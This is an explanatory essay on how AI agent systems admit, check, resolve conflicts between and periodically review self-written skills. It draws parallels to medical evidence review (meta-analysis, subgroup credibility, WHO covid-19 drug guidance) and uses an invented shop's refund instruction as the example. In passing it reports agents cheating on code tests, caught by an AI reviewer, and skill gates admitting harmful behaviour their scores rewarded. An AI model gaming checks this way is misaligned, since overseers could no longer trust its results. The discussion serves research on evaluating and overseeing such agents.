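Feng and colleagues' EvoMoSkill also checks where a new skill will apply. The skill's description must match enough tasks of the intended type and none of the other tasks in the check. The skill must also produce a gain in a minimum share of repeated comparisons. Replacing the repeated comparisons with a single run lowered test scores in eight of nine settings, and by 4.6 points on average.

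*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared admitting skills with and without a gate. The agent worked through 50 computer terminal tasks five times and wrote new skills after each round. Without a gate, its success rate rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, then fell to 50% as the library grew to 179 skills. With a gate, the rate rose every round and reached 72% with 37 skills.

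The gate has two stages. A new skill must first have the right format, must not lower the success rate on 14 held-out tasks, and must pass one review by a language model for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The system then builds the active library one skill at a time and adds a skill only if the whole set does better with it. Shang and colleagues removed each check in turn:

| Gate | Success rate after five rounds |
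|---|---|
| All checks | 72% |
| No format check | 70% |
| No model review | 68% |
| No test of the skills together | 64% |
| No replay on held-out tasks | 62% |

The two tests of behaviour mattered most. Timing mattered too. Deleting eight harmful skills after the fifth round recovered only 2 points, because the agent had read them while writing later skills, which remained.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because these scores come from the same 50 tasks that produced the skills and the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. On 200 shell-command tasks from another benchmark, the agent scored 57.5% with three handwritten skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one. The gate still helped, but by 3.5 points instead of 22. Shang and colleagues suggest that bad skills do less damage on short tasks.

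### How chance gets through a gate

A small held-out set can make a useless edit look good. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, simulated testing a "new" skill that was identical to the old one. With at most 30 tasks, a gate that accepts any skill with a higher score in a single run let the unchanged skill through 24% to 41% of the time. If the chance is 30% and the attempts are independent, the gate has an 88% chance of accepting at least one of six unchanged drafts.

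Requiring the improvement to appear again in a second run reduced false acceptances to between 6% and 17%, but the gate then kept only 55% to 94% of edits that really solved two more tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also ran SkillOpt and two similar systems on long tasks, such as customer service and business workflows. On average, the 16 resulting skills had a success rate 0.1 points higher than the handwritten skill they started from. They also made the agent read about 16% more text, mainly because half of the added rules required it to recheck its work. A gate based only on success doesn't count this extra reading, although a guideline panel would ask about it.

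Different starting points may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and SkillOpt's large gains. Yang and colleagues measured their main gain against having no skill. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the handwritten skill with a three-word one, SkillOpt and a rival raised one model's success on business workflows by 18.3 and 19.4 points, but only to about the level it reached when it started from the handwritten skill. Yang and colleagues did beat human-written skills on their own benchmarks, which mostly had shorter tasks. A shop that already has a sensible refund policy should therefore expect learned instructions to help less than a shop that has none.

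The refund instruction can pass even a large, repeated test. In the invented control runs, refunds succeeded slightly more often with the instruction than without it, so a gate that only counts successes would approve it. But such a gate gives every failure the same weight, and a double payment may cost far more than a refund that a person has to finish. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) found in its experiments that a gate could admit harmful behaviour if the gate's score rewarded that behaviour. The shop therefore needs a separate limit on double payments.

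### When the same model writes and judges

Some systems, such as Ratchet, use a single model to write and maintain skills. Zep assigns checking to a second model role. Chalef and colleagues argue that checking a claim is a narrower task than writing a procedure, and that separate verdicts leave a record for auditors.

The two roles can still run on the same model and share its mistakes. If the model treats a timeout as proof that the request was lost, it may write the refund instruction in the first role and then judge it well supported in the second. Using a different model for the second role helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

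A model's review works best when the fault is visible in the text. In Vaid's experiments, the AI reviewer read the code and caught nearly every cheat. But a skill can read well and still lower the success rate, which may be why the replay mattered more than the model's review in the tests by Shang and colleagues.

Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, use the same model to run and test skills without asking for its opinion. For each action in past runs, their system calculates:

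ratio = probability of the action with the revised skill / probability of the action with the old skill

The system combines these ratios with the rewards that followed the actions. A good revision makes the model more likely to repeat actions that led to above-average results. The rewards come from the environment, so the assessment of a revision doesn't depend on the model alone.

This method needs no new runs, which would suit a shop that can't safely repeat real payments. *TeleTune* (2026) describes another gate that uses only recorded cases. But records contain only what agents did. If no agent ever checked for an earlier payment before resending a refund, past runs can't show how well that check would have worked.

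### How many clean uses are enough

The amount of evidence the shop needs depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that passing a timed-out refund to a person takes 2 euros of staff time, which the shop saves if the agent resends the refund. A double payment costs 80 euros, made up of the second 40-euro refund and 40 euros of work to trace it. If *p* is the share of resent refunds that pay the customer twice, then:

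average value of one use = 2 − 80*p*

The shop breaks even when *p* is 2/80, or 2.5%. The estimated range for its current provider, 3% to 30%, is all above that. At the observed rate of 10%, each use loses the shop 6 euros on average, so it should reject the instruction for that provider.

Now suppose the shop starts using a second provider, where the agent has resent 20 refunds without a duplicate. If each use has a probability *p* of causing a duplicate, the chance of *n* clean uses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 20 uses, that chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean uses, which gives 15%. At that rate the shop would lose 10 euros per use on average, so 20 clean uses are far from enough.

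To bring the upper limit down to 2.5%, the shop needs 3/0.025, or about 120 clean uses. If one duplicate turns up, it needs about 190 uses in total. The uses should also come from different days, so that a single breakdown doesn't supply most of them.

The figure of 120 depends on how sure the shop wants to be. If it cared only about the average cost, it could apply MSCE's smoothed rate to duplicates, which gives 1/(*n* + 2) when there have been none. This falls to 2.5% after 38 clean uses. A shop that worries about a run of angry customers, or about its auditors, would prefer the stricter figure of 120. The shop can't settle this choice with statistics alone, just as a guideline panel can't use them to work out how much patients fear a side effect.

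The size of the refund matters too, if tracing a duplicate always costs 40 euros:

| Refund | Cost of a duplicate | Break-even rate | Clean uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 50 euros | 1 in 25 | 75 |
| 40 euros | 80 euros | 1 in 40 | 120 |
| 200 euros | 240 euros | 1 in 120 | 360 |

One verified success may be enough to admit an instruction that can do almost no harm, such as where to look for a file. Zep's default of automatic approval makes sense for such instructions but is hard to justify for a tool that moves money.

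Never resending a refund is safe, but the shop goes on paying 2 euros per ticket and doesn't get the missing evidence about duplicates. If the agent resends after every timeout, 120 uses will take 12 weeks at ten timeouts a week. If the true rate of duplicates is 10%, about 12 customers would be paid twice, at a net cost of 720 euros. The shop could stop at the first duplicate, but the accounts department takes five days to find one, and by then the agent would have resent about seven more refunds.

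A narrow, supervised trial gives the shop the evidence at much lower risk. When the agent proposes to resend a refund, a person first checks whether the provider has already paid. If it has, the person stops the second payment and records that the instruction would have caused a duplicate. Checking 120 tickets costs 240 euros of staff time, which the shop would have spent anyway.

The trial is only as reliable as the provider's records, which may lag behind the actual payments, so the accounts department should still compare the books with the bank. If there are no duplicates, the shop could let the agent resend 10-euro refunds by itself after 75 tickets and 40-euro refunds after 120. Refunds of 200 euros would still need a person's approval.

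## Handling conflicting evidence

Suppose the invented shop now runs its supervised trial with two payment providers, A and B, and starts its counts from zero. A person checks every resend the agent proposes. With provider A, resending would have led to exactly one payment in all 12 cases. With provider B, it would have done so in 5 of 10 cases, and in the other five the customer would have been paid twice.

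Adding the tickets together gives 17 successes in 22, or 77%, which doesn't match either provider's success rate. Using only the most recent ticket is no better, because the verdict on the instruction would then depend on which provider handled that ticket.

### Pooling results and measuring disagreement

An instruction that succeeds 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 uses, so dropping instructions whenever they fail would soon leave few. Chance also affects new medical studies as much as old ones, so reviewers combine both in a meta-analysis. They calculate the difference between the treated and untreated groups within each study, then average these differences, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Pooling all the patients as if they were in one study would mix the treatment's effect with other differences between the studies.

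An average can hide disagreement, so reviewers also measure how much the studies differ, which they call heterogeneity. Suppose that ten shops, each with a different provider, test the refund instruction in randomised experiments with about 500 runs per group. In five shops it raises the success rate by 10 points, and in the other five it lowers it by 2. The average effect is a gain of 4 points. Each result has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 2 points. Then:

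*Q* = sum of (effect − average)² / (standard error)² = 10 × 6²/2² = 90

*I*² = (*Q* − (number of studies − 1)) / *Q* = (90 − 9)/90 = 90%

If the ten results differed only by chance, *Q* would be about 9. *I*² estimates the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. Cochrane's handbook describes an *I*² of 75% or more as considerable heterogeneity.

*I*² depends on the size of the studies as well as the spread of their effects, so a high value doesn't mean the effects are far apart. With only 55 runs per group, the standard error would be about 6 points. The same ten results would then give a *Q* of 10 and an *I*² of 10%, although they would still differ by 12 points.

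A prediction interval is more useful to someone who has to act. It estimates the range in which the effect would probably fall in a new but similar setting. For the ten larger experiments, the two ranges are:

95% confidence interval for the average effect = 4 ± 1.96 × 2, or about 0 to 8 points

95% prediction interval = 4 ± 2.31 × √(36 + 4), or about −11 to +19 points

In the second formula, 36 is the estimated variance of the true effects between providers, 4 is the squared standard error of the average, and 2.31 allows for having only ten studies. An eleventh shop that saw only the confidence interval would expect a small benefit, but the prediction interval shows that the instruction could also do serious harm with that shop's provider. The prediction interval is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, and here they fall into two clusters.

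Reviewers then look for a cause of the difference. If the five providers with gains all ignore repeated requests and the other five pay them, a separate average for each group is more useful than one overall average. If they find no convincing cause, reviewers who use GRADE consider lowering their rating of the evidence's certainty because the results are inconsistent.

### When to believe a subgroup

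It is easy to find a cause after seeing the results. Patients differ in age, weight, sex and dozens of other ways, and a drug will seem to work better in some groups by chance alone. In 2020, Schandelmaier and colleagues published a checklist for judging claims that a treatment works better in some groups than in others, called ICEMAN (Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses).

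To assess a single trial, users of ICEMAN check whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference and whether earlier evidence supports it. They also check whether a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation, and whether the researchers tested only a few subgroups and avoided arbitrary cut-off points. For a meta-analysis, they also consider whether the comparison was made within trials or between them. If a drug worked in a trial of young patients and failed in a trial of old ones, the difference may be due to age, or to the hospitals, the dose or the year. Users then rate the claim's credibility from very low to high.

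A statistical test has to compare subgroups with each other to show that an effect differs between them. Researchers sometimes report that a drug had a significant effect in men but not in women and conclude that it works only in men. The effect could be the same in both, and the trial may have included too few women to detect it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) used criteria of this kind in its guideline on drugs for covid-19. Rochwerg, Agoritsas and colleagues (2020), in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, describe how the panel split its advice on corticosteroids, which are cheap anti-inflammatory drugs:

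| Patients | Deaths within 28 days, per 1,000 patients | 95% interval | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 87 fewer | 124 fewer to 41 fewer | Strong, for |
| Severe | 67 fewer | 100 fewer to 27 fewer | Strong, for |
| Non-severe | 39 more | 12 fewer to 107 more | Conditional, against |

The panel based its separate recommendations for severe and non-severe cases mainly on RECOVERY, a British trial that had randomised 6,425 hospital patients. The trial included both groups, so the panel could compare them directly, and it judged the difference in treatment effect credible enough to separate them. A single average would have hidden the possible harm to patients with non-severe disease.

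### WHO's changing advice on remdesivir

Remdesivir is an antiviral drug that doctors give through a drip. By October 2020, four randomised trials had tested it in hospital patients, and they seemed to disagree. *Key summary of German national treatment guidance for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* reports the main results:

| Trial | Patients | Result with remdesivir |
|---|---|---|
| Wang (China) | 237 | No faster improvement |
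| ACTT-1 | 1,062 | Median recovery in 10 days instead of 15; 11.4% died instead of 15.2% |
| SIMPLE-Moderate | 596 | Inconclusive |
| SOLIDARITY (WHO) | 5,451 | No benefit for deaths, ventilation or length of stay |

The trials' findings on deaths conflicted less than they appear to. The 95% interval for ACTT-1 ran from a 48% reduction in the death rate to a 3% increase, so its result was compatible with a small effect or none. When WHO's reviewers pooled data on 7,333 patients from the four trials, they estimated 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Therapeutics and Covid-19* gives the interval as 29 fewer to 11 more. SOLIDARITY dominated this result because it supplied about three quarters of the patients, not because it was the newest trial.

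In November 2020 the panel made a conditional recommendation against remdesivir for hospital patients, however severe their illness. The certainty of the evidence was low, because of a risk of bias and wide intervals, and Rochwerg and colleagues explain that the recommendation didn't mean the drug had been proved useless. The panel thought a new and costly drug should have to show a benefit before hospitals diverted money and staff to it.

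Other bodies drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. The German guideline panel made no recommendation for or against remdesivir for patients who needed oxygen but not a ventilator. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug a week after the SOLIDARITY results appeared. The review *Remdesivir in treating hospitalized patients with COVID-19* attributes the approval mainly to ACTT-1. Pooling the trials gives their average result, but a panel still has to decide how much an uncertain benefit is worth.

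The pooled data also contained a hint that patients who were not critically ill might benefit. The WHO panel didn't act on it because the trial investigators had not predicted the direction of the difference, there was little earlier evidence for it, and the cut-off points between groups were fairly arbitrary. All three are weaknesses by ICEMAN's standards. The panel did encourage further trials that could test particular groups of patients.

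Timing could also explain the disagreement, since an antiviral might work only early in an infection. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, summarises a trial in which patients had been ill for a median of nine days before they joined. By day 29, 8% of patients given remdesivir had died, compared with 9% of those not given it. A planned comparison by length of illness found no significant difference in how patients were doing on day 15. A reviewer who pooled this trial with SOLIDARITY would also have to avoid double-counting the 440 people who were in both.

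Trials in people who were not yet in hospital gave a clearer result. In the best known, by Gottlieb and colleagues, 2 of 279 high-risk patients given a three-day course of remdesivir were hospitalised with covid-19, compared with 15 of 283 given placebo. In April 2022 WHO conditionally recommended the drug for patients with non-severe covid-19 at the highest risk of hospital admission (*Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, 2022). This did not contradict the older trials, which had mostly measured survival in sicker patients.

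SOLIDARITY published its final results, from 8,275 patients, in May 2022. Among patients on oxygen but not on a ventilator, 14.6% died with remdesivir and 16.3% without it. Among those on a ventilator, the figures were 42.1% and 38.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In September, according to Medical Xpress' *Twelfth version of living guideline issued for drugs for COVID-19* (2022), WHO conditionally recommended the drug for severe covid-19 and conditionally recommended against it for critical covid-19.

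The subgroup finding that the panel set aside in 2020 thus turned out to be roughly right. The earlier decision still wasn't a mistake, because most subgroup claims with the same weaknesses turn out to be wrong. But WHO advised against remdesivir for nearly two years, and if the final SOLIDARITY estimate is correct, the drug would have prevented about 17 deaths per 1,000 patients on oxygen. Whether remdesivir reduces deaths is still not fully settled. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors that cites WHO's August 2025 guideline, advises them to consider the drug in severe disease and describes the evidence of fewer deaths as low certainty.

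Advice can also differ between groups when the drug works equally well in all of them. The November 2023 version of the guideline, still cited under its original date as Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2020), *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, divides patients with non-severe disease by their risk of hospital admission. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug prevents two in three admissions:

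| Risk without the drug | Reduction, in points | WHO's advice on remdesivir |
|---|---|---|
| High (6%) | 4 | Conditional, for |
| Moderate (3%) | 2 | Conditional, against |
| Low (0.5%) | 0.3 | Strong, against |

The panel considered a reduction of 1.5 points important. Remdesivir probably achieves that in patients at moderate risk, but the panel advised against it for them because three days of infusions are a burden and patients can take another antiviral as tablets. The shop might find the same pattern, since an instruction that halves failed refunds is worth more with a provider that fails often than with one that rarely does.

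### Is provider B really different?

The shop can test its own subgroup with Fisher's exact test, which works for small numbers. If the five failures had fallen at random among the 22 tickets, the probability that all five would belong to provider B's ten tickets is:

*p* = (ways to choose 5 of 10 tickets) / (ways to choose 5 of 22 tickets) = 252/26,334 = 0.0096

A p-value of about 0.01 looks convincing if the shop compared only the two providers. It is weaker evidence if an engineer searched through ten attributes, such as refund size, currency, weekday and the customer's language, and picked out the provider because it stood out. If the attributes are independent and none of them matters, the chance that at least one gives a result this extreme is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about one in ten.

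Here is how the claim does on ICEMAN's questions for a single trial:

| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Did anyone predict the direction? | No, the engineer noticed it afterwards |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Perhaps, if provider B's documentation says that it pays repeated requests |
| Is chance an unlikely explanation? | *p* is about 0.01 before allowing for the search; ICEMAN treats chance as unlikely at 0.005 or below |
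| Did the engineer test only a few attributes? | No, ten |
| Are the cut-off points arbitrary? | No, a provider is a category |

This lead is plausible but needs a new test. The engineer could write down the prediction that resending fails more often with B, then stage ten new timeouts with each provider. The new result would not need correcting for multiple comparisons, because the engineer is now testing only one attribute instead of ten. Reading the provider's documentation, or asking its support staff how it handles repeated requests, might explain more than reviewing another 50 tickets.

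The shop would also need control runs with each provider, because ICEMAN assesses differences in a treatment's effect and the shop has only success rates. More tickets of the same kind can't fill that gap. As before, only the risk of double payments can be assessed without control runs.

Whether or not the two providers differ, the agent should not yet resend refunds on its own. In the previous section's calculation, resending a 40-euro refund pays off only if fewer than 2.5% of resends cause a double payment. If the providers are alike, the rate is 5 in 22, or 23%, and each unsupervised resend would lose about 16 euros on average with either. If they differ, the rate with B is around 50% and each resend there would lose about 38 euros, while A has only 12 of the 120 clean cases that the shop wanted. The difference between providers matters only for deciding whether to continue the supervised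 trial with A.

### Conflict rules in agent systems

Agent memory systems need a rule for conflicts too, and most apply it without a panel. One system that the earlier sections did not cover comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, whose name stands for Self-Evolving Library Management. A language model reads traces in which the agent used its skills and then adds, edits, deletes, upvotes or downvotes skills. The rules of five systems differ a good deal:

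| System | What happens when new evidence contradicts an entry |
|---|---|
| Dreams | A model writes a new memory store with the latest value and leaves the old store unchanged |
| Zep Agent Skills | The skill disappears from search until the conflict is resolved |
| WikiTrace | Both lessons stay, and the prompt tells the agent to check their sources |
| MSCE | The procedure stays, but with narrower limits or a warning; it retires if its estimated gain remains negative |
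| SELM | Each downvote takes one point off the skill's confidence score, and the skill retires below zero |

### When the latest value should win

Anthropic states that when Dreams reorganises an agent's memory, it replaces stale or contradicted entries "with the latest value". This is the right rule for a fact that has changed. Suppose the shop's memory contains the entry "This provider accepts refunds for 90 days" and the provider shortens the period to 60. One new session showing the 60-day period should override a hundred old sessions that confirm the 90 days, because the old sessions describe a policy that no longer exists.

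WHO followed the same logic when it withdrew its support for the covid-19 antibodies mentioned earlier, after the virus had changed. Its panel required much less evidence to stop using them than it would have to start. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the panel accepted laboratory tests as enough to rule out a benefit against the new variants, though good laboratory results would not have been enough to establish one. The shop could do the same. The agent should immediately stop resending refunds if provider A announces that it will no longer recognise repeated requests, but the shop should run a test if provider B announces that it will begin to recognise them.

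A procedure is different because some failures may be expected. After 12 successes and one failure, the observed success rate is still 92%. A latest-value rule, applied literally to the shop's 22 tickets, would leave the agent with "send it again" if the last ticket went through provider A, and perhaps with "never send it again" if that ticket was one of the failures with provider B.

An instruction may rest on a claim that allows no exceptions, such as "this provider never pays the same request twice". One verified double payment disproves that claim, however many earlier uses caused no double payment. A reviewer should therefore check whether a new case only counts against the instruction's success rate or disproves an assumption the instruction depends on.

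If Dreams produces a bad replacement, a person can compare it with the old store, which remains available, and discard the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that developers can choose between automatic updates and reviewing changes first. They can also give Dreams general guidance, including which content to preserve. The shop could ask it to keep payment procedures unchanged, let it update refund periods and opening hours automatically, and have a person review any conflict about payments. But this guidance works at the level of topics, and Anthropic warns that instructions to change a particular sentence generally have no effect. It advises developers to edit individual entries directly.

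The latest value can also be wrong. An agent may have misread a page or looked at a test account, so even a new fact needs a source that someone can check before it replaces an older one.

### Suspending a skill or asking the agent to judge

Chalef and colleagues explain that when Zep Agent Skills records a conflict between new evidence and a current skill, it keeps the skill out of search until someone resolves the conflict. Zep applies related changes together or not at all, so a reviewer can't approve a new skill and overlook its conflict with an old one.

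This rule suits the refund instruction because, during the suspension, having a person handle a timed-out refund costs 2 euros, far less than the expected loss from resending with B. The same rule would be a poor choice for an instruction on where to find an invoice, because a mistake there wastes only a few seconds, while a suspension could slow down every ticket until somebody dealt with it.

If Zep doesn't record a conflict, a verified failure only lowers the skill's search weight. Suppose the refund instruction has four supporting attempt families and a prior worth five trials, as before. Its weight would be 0.94 after the 12 successes with provider A, then fall to 0.78 after the ten mixed results with B. The agent would be somewhat less likely to find the instruction with either provider, even though all the failures came from B. Separate skills for the two providers would avoid this,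 but someone has to notice the difference first.

WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system for linking each lesson to its source run, lets the agent choose between conflicting lessons. This is a good approach when the source runs show why the lessons conflict. An agent that finds "send it again" beside "don't resend, the customer may be paid twice" can open both runs and see that they involved different providers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, access to the sources reduced failures caused by wrong or misapplied lessons.

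Two opposing lessons look equally strong even if one represents a common result and the other a rare one. An agent that opens one successful run and one failed run can't see the overall counts of 12 out of 12 and 5 out of 10. It also has to resolve the conflict again in every session, and two agents may resolve it differently. For a conflict about rates, a table of counts by provider would help the agent more than two complete traces.

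### Turning counterexamples into limits

Tang and colleagues designed MSCE to recalculate a procedure's estimated gain when evidence contradicts it, rather than overwrite the procedure. If the gain stays negative, MSCE retires the procedure. If recent cases no longer fit the procedure at all, MSCE derives a new one from the evidence and may rebuild the skill. If the mismatch is less severe, counterexamples narrow the conditions under which the skill applies or add a warning about what to avoid. A user who rejects a result can also cause MSCE to narrow those conditions.

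For the refund instruction, the limit "only with provider A" might be right. Unlike replacing or suspending the instruction, this limit keeps what worked. But adding limits is risky because each one is a claim about a subgroup made after seeing the results. Suppose that all five failures with B also happened at the weekend and involved customers abroad. A model that reads the traces could write "only on weekdays" or "only for domestic customers", and either limit would fit all the evidence. With the first, the agent would keep resending refunds with B on weekdays.

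Repeatedly narrowing an instruction also makes it look better than it is, because if the system excludes every group in which a failure occurred, only successes remain. The shop should therefore test the narrower instruction on new tickets. Until then, it can treat the limit as a precaution, which needs less proof than a claim that the instruction is safe within the limit.

One part of MSCE is more careful. When similar situations repeatedly lead to very different results, and the worse results are backed by failures or user corrections, MSCE can record which action to prefer and which to avoid. The record links to the evidence and has its own reliability score, so later feedback can weaken or retire it, as could happen with a mistaken warning about weekends.

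MSCE can also miss a conflict. It does not match a trace to a procedure if their error signatures conflict or their domain tags are incompatible, even when the texts are similar. This keeps unrelated problems apart, but if provider B returned a different error code from provider A, the failures with B might never count against the refund procedure.

### Scores that fall with each failure

SELM gives every skill two scores. The confidence score changes by one point with each upvote or downvote. The utility score is a moving average of results, in which the latest batch of tasks has a weight of 0.4:

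new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average result in the latest batch

The system retires a skill if its confidence falls below zero or its utility falls below a set threshold. Gradual scores make sense for frequent tasks that take few resources in a changing environment. A single failure in a large batch hardly changes the score, but several bad batches in a row soon lower it because older successes count for less over time.

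However, a batch's size does not affect its weight. Suppose a skill has a utility of 1. If the agent uses it once in the next batch and it fails, its utility drops to 0.6, the same as if it had failed 50 times out of 50. The order of the batches also affects the result. From a starting value of 0.5, the 22 refund tickets would give a utility of 0.62 if the batch from provider A came first and 0.70 if the batch from provider B came first. The pooled success rate would be 77% in either order. Downvotes have a similar weakness, since each subtracts one point whether it is based on one failure or many.

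SELM does look for causes. It sorts traces by type of task before a model analyses them, so a failure in one type of work is less likely to change a skill meant for another. The sorting would separate the two providers only if the shop had put them in separate categories.

It also gives priority to surprising traces, measuring surprise by the gap between a task's result and the average utility of the skills involved. For a skill with a good record, that means studying the failures first, which is sensible for finding out what went wrong. But if there are more traces than the model can analyse, it will read a disproportionate share of failures and could downvote a skill that usually works.

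Hu and colleagues found that the utility score was useful overall. Removing it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a set of spreadsheet tasks from 56.5% to 46.3%. Changing the weight of the latest batch from 0.4 to 0.2 or 0.6 lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points, whereas a weight of 0.8 lowered it by 3.4. These results support keeping a running record and not letting the newest batch dominate it. But they come from one model and one benchmark, and they don't show whether SELM retires the right skill when results from two groups of cases conflict. In the refund example, any single score for the instruction would still combine results from a provider where it has always worked with results from one where it fails half the time.

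## Deciding when to review an instruction

Suppose provider A passes the invented shop's supervised trial. In all 120 cases, resending a timed-out refund would have led to exactly one payment, because A's system recognises a repeated request by its reference number and ignores it. The shop now lets the agent resend A's 40-euro refunds unsupervised, about ten a week.

Three months later, A updates its software, which now deletes reference numbers after 20 seconds. The agent waits 30 seconds before it resends a refund, so A's system treats the second request as new. As in the first example, one timed-out refund in ten had already gone through, and those customers now receive two payments. The shop loses 6 euros per use on average. The error message and the confirmations are the same as before and every ticket still closes, so staff have no obvious reason to investigate, and something other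 than a failed ticket has to start a review.

### How fast medical advice ages

The traditional approach in medicine is to give a whole guideline one review date, often three to five years away. Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, examined 17 guidelines that a US government agency still had in circulation. They surveyed the original panel members and searched for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the evidence on the last was inconclusive. About a tenth of the guidelines were outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, so they recommended a check every three years.

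The systematic reviews behind guidelines age at different speeds. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews until new evidence gave a reason to update them, such as a new harm or a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect. The median time was 5.5 years, but 23 reviews reached that point within two years and seven had reached it by publication. Reviews of heart and circulation treatments needed updating 2.7 times as fast as others. Reviews whose original studies disagreed needed updating about twice as fast, so conflicting evidence is a reason to check again soon.

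Individual recommendations can become outdated well before the guideline as a whole. *Living systematic reviews* (Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of guidelines from Spain's national health service in which a fifth of the recommendations were out of date after three years.

McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, measured how long advice lasted in a field that changed unusually fast. They tracked 1,182 recommendations in 26 covid-19 guidelines from NICE, the body that issues guidelines for England's health service, until NICE updated or withdrew them:

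| Type of recommendation | Number | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 205 | 335 days |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 368 days |
| Organisation of services | 620 | 739 days |
| Treatment without drugs | 80 | 775 days |
| All types | 1,182 | 739 days |

Drug advice probably did age faster, since new trials kept appearing. But the longer lifespans may depend more on when NICE cleared out old recommendations than on how long the advice stayed valid. In most categories, the 75th percentile of lifespans was between 775 and 795 days, which suggests that NICE withdrew many recommendations together. Some of the shortest lifespans ended when NICE edited a recommendation for clarity or gave it a new link.

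Variation within a category matters more for setting review dates. A quarter of the drug recommendations lasted less than 161 days, and another quarter lasted more than 775. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) had already pointed out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that a fixed review date wastes work in a field that changes slowly and comes too late in one that changes quickly.

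### Living guidelines

Akl and colleagues define a living guideline as a way of updating individual recommendations as soon as relevant new evidence appears, so the recommendations do not share a single review date. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) sets a working standard of searching for new studies every three months and considering updated recommendations every six. Developers can vary this schedule. Australia's covid-19 guideline team at first searched every day, while its stroke guideline team searched monthly and eventually consulted its panels only every six months unless a critical study appeared.

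This work takes a lot of resources, so Akl and colleagues reserve it for recommendations that meet three conditions. The advice must matter to its users, new evidence must have a reasonable chance of changing it, and researchers must be producing such evidence. Recommendations can also depend on one another. If a panel changes its advice on which test to use, it may have to reconsider the treatment that follows from the test. The shop's refund instruction has the same kind of dependence, because resending is safe only if the agent waits for less time than A keeps reference numbers. A change to the waiting time, even for an unrelated reason, should therefore trigger a review of the refund instruction.

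Panels rarely rewrite a recommendation after every new study. The handbook describes triggers that a panel can set in advance, and each has an equivalent in the shop:

| Trigger | In a living guideline | For the refund instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Size | New studies include a set number of patients or events | The bank has confirmed 50 more refunds |
| Precision | The new confidence interval would move across a decision threshold | The upper limit for double payments rises above 2.5% |
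| Certainty | The GRADE rating would change | The first control runs with provider A arrive |
| Size of effect | The effect reaches a size that the panel agreed would matter | The benefit falls below one successful refund in 100 |

The panel has to agree on the triggers beforehand, because otherwise its members could call for a review only when the new results suit them. The shop's support manager, who has a target for closed tickets, would face the same temptation. One drawback of triggers is that studies that don't set one off pile up. Under the handbook, developers should report these studies openly and set a time for dealing with them.

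Changes other than new research can also make advice outdated. NHMRC's *Updating* (2024), guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, lists six situations that call for an update, including changes in the available treatments, in the value people place on an outcome and in the resources for health care. It asks developers to mark every recommendation with the dates of its last and next evidence reviews. Settled advice may go five to ten years before its next review, but advice in a very active field needs one at least every year. Setting a date provides a prompt for review if all the other triggers fail.

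NHMRC also distinguishes active monitoring, in which a team looks for changes, from passive monitoring, in which it waits to hear about them from users or news alerts. Passive monitoring takes less work, but it would work badly for the shop because customers complain when a refund doesn't arrive, while far fewer will complain about receiving 40 euros too much.

### Signals that call for an update

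Researchers in Ottawa drew up a list of signals for deciding whether a systematic review needs updating, which *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* reproduces. The first three can invalidate the review's conclusion:

| Ottawa signal | What it means in medicine | Equivalent for the refund instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing findings | A major new trial or review describes the treatment in opposite terms | In new control runs, refunds succeed less often with the instruction |
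| Substantial harm | New evidence of harm calls the treatment into question | Bank records show a double payment |
| Superior new treatment | Another treatment turns out to be significantly better | Provider A adds a way to check whether it has already paid a refund |

Another four signals suggest a major change: a smaller but still important shift in effectiveness, an expansion of the treatment's use, an important new caveat, and an opposite finding from a less authoritative source. There are also two numerical signals, which are a result that becomes statistically significant and a relative change of at least 50% in the size of the effect.

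The third signal is easy to miss in an agent's records, so someone has to watch for new tools as well as for failures. Suppose A's system still ignored repeated requests and also offered a new payment lookup. The refund instruction would keep succeeding as often as before, so no score based on its own results would fall, even though looking up the payment first might work better.

The same source describes a second method, from the research institute RAND, that combines a limited search with experts' opinions. It sorts each conclusion into one of four groups, from still valid to out of date. RAND reserves the out-of-date group for cases that a limited search can settle, such as the withdrawal of a drug from the market. An announcement from provider A that it had shortened the life of reference numbers would be just as decisive.

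### The cost of looking often

Checking more often finds real changes sooner but also produces more false alarms. Suppose an instruction has no effect and the shop compares it with control runs. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If the shop instead tests five times at equal intervals as the runs accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With 20 tests it is about 25%, and if the shop never stops testing, a false alarm is certain eventually. Five tests on separate sets of runs would have a higher chance of a false alarm, 1 − 0.95⁵ or 23%, because tests on accumulating runs reuse earlier data and so tend to agree.

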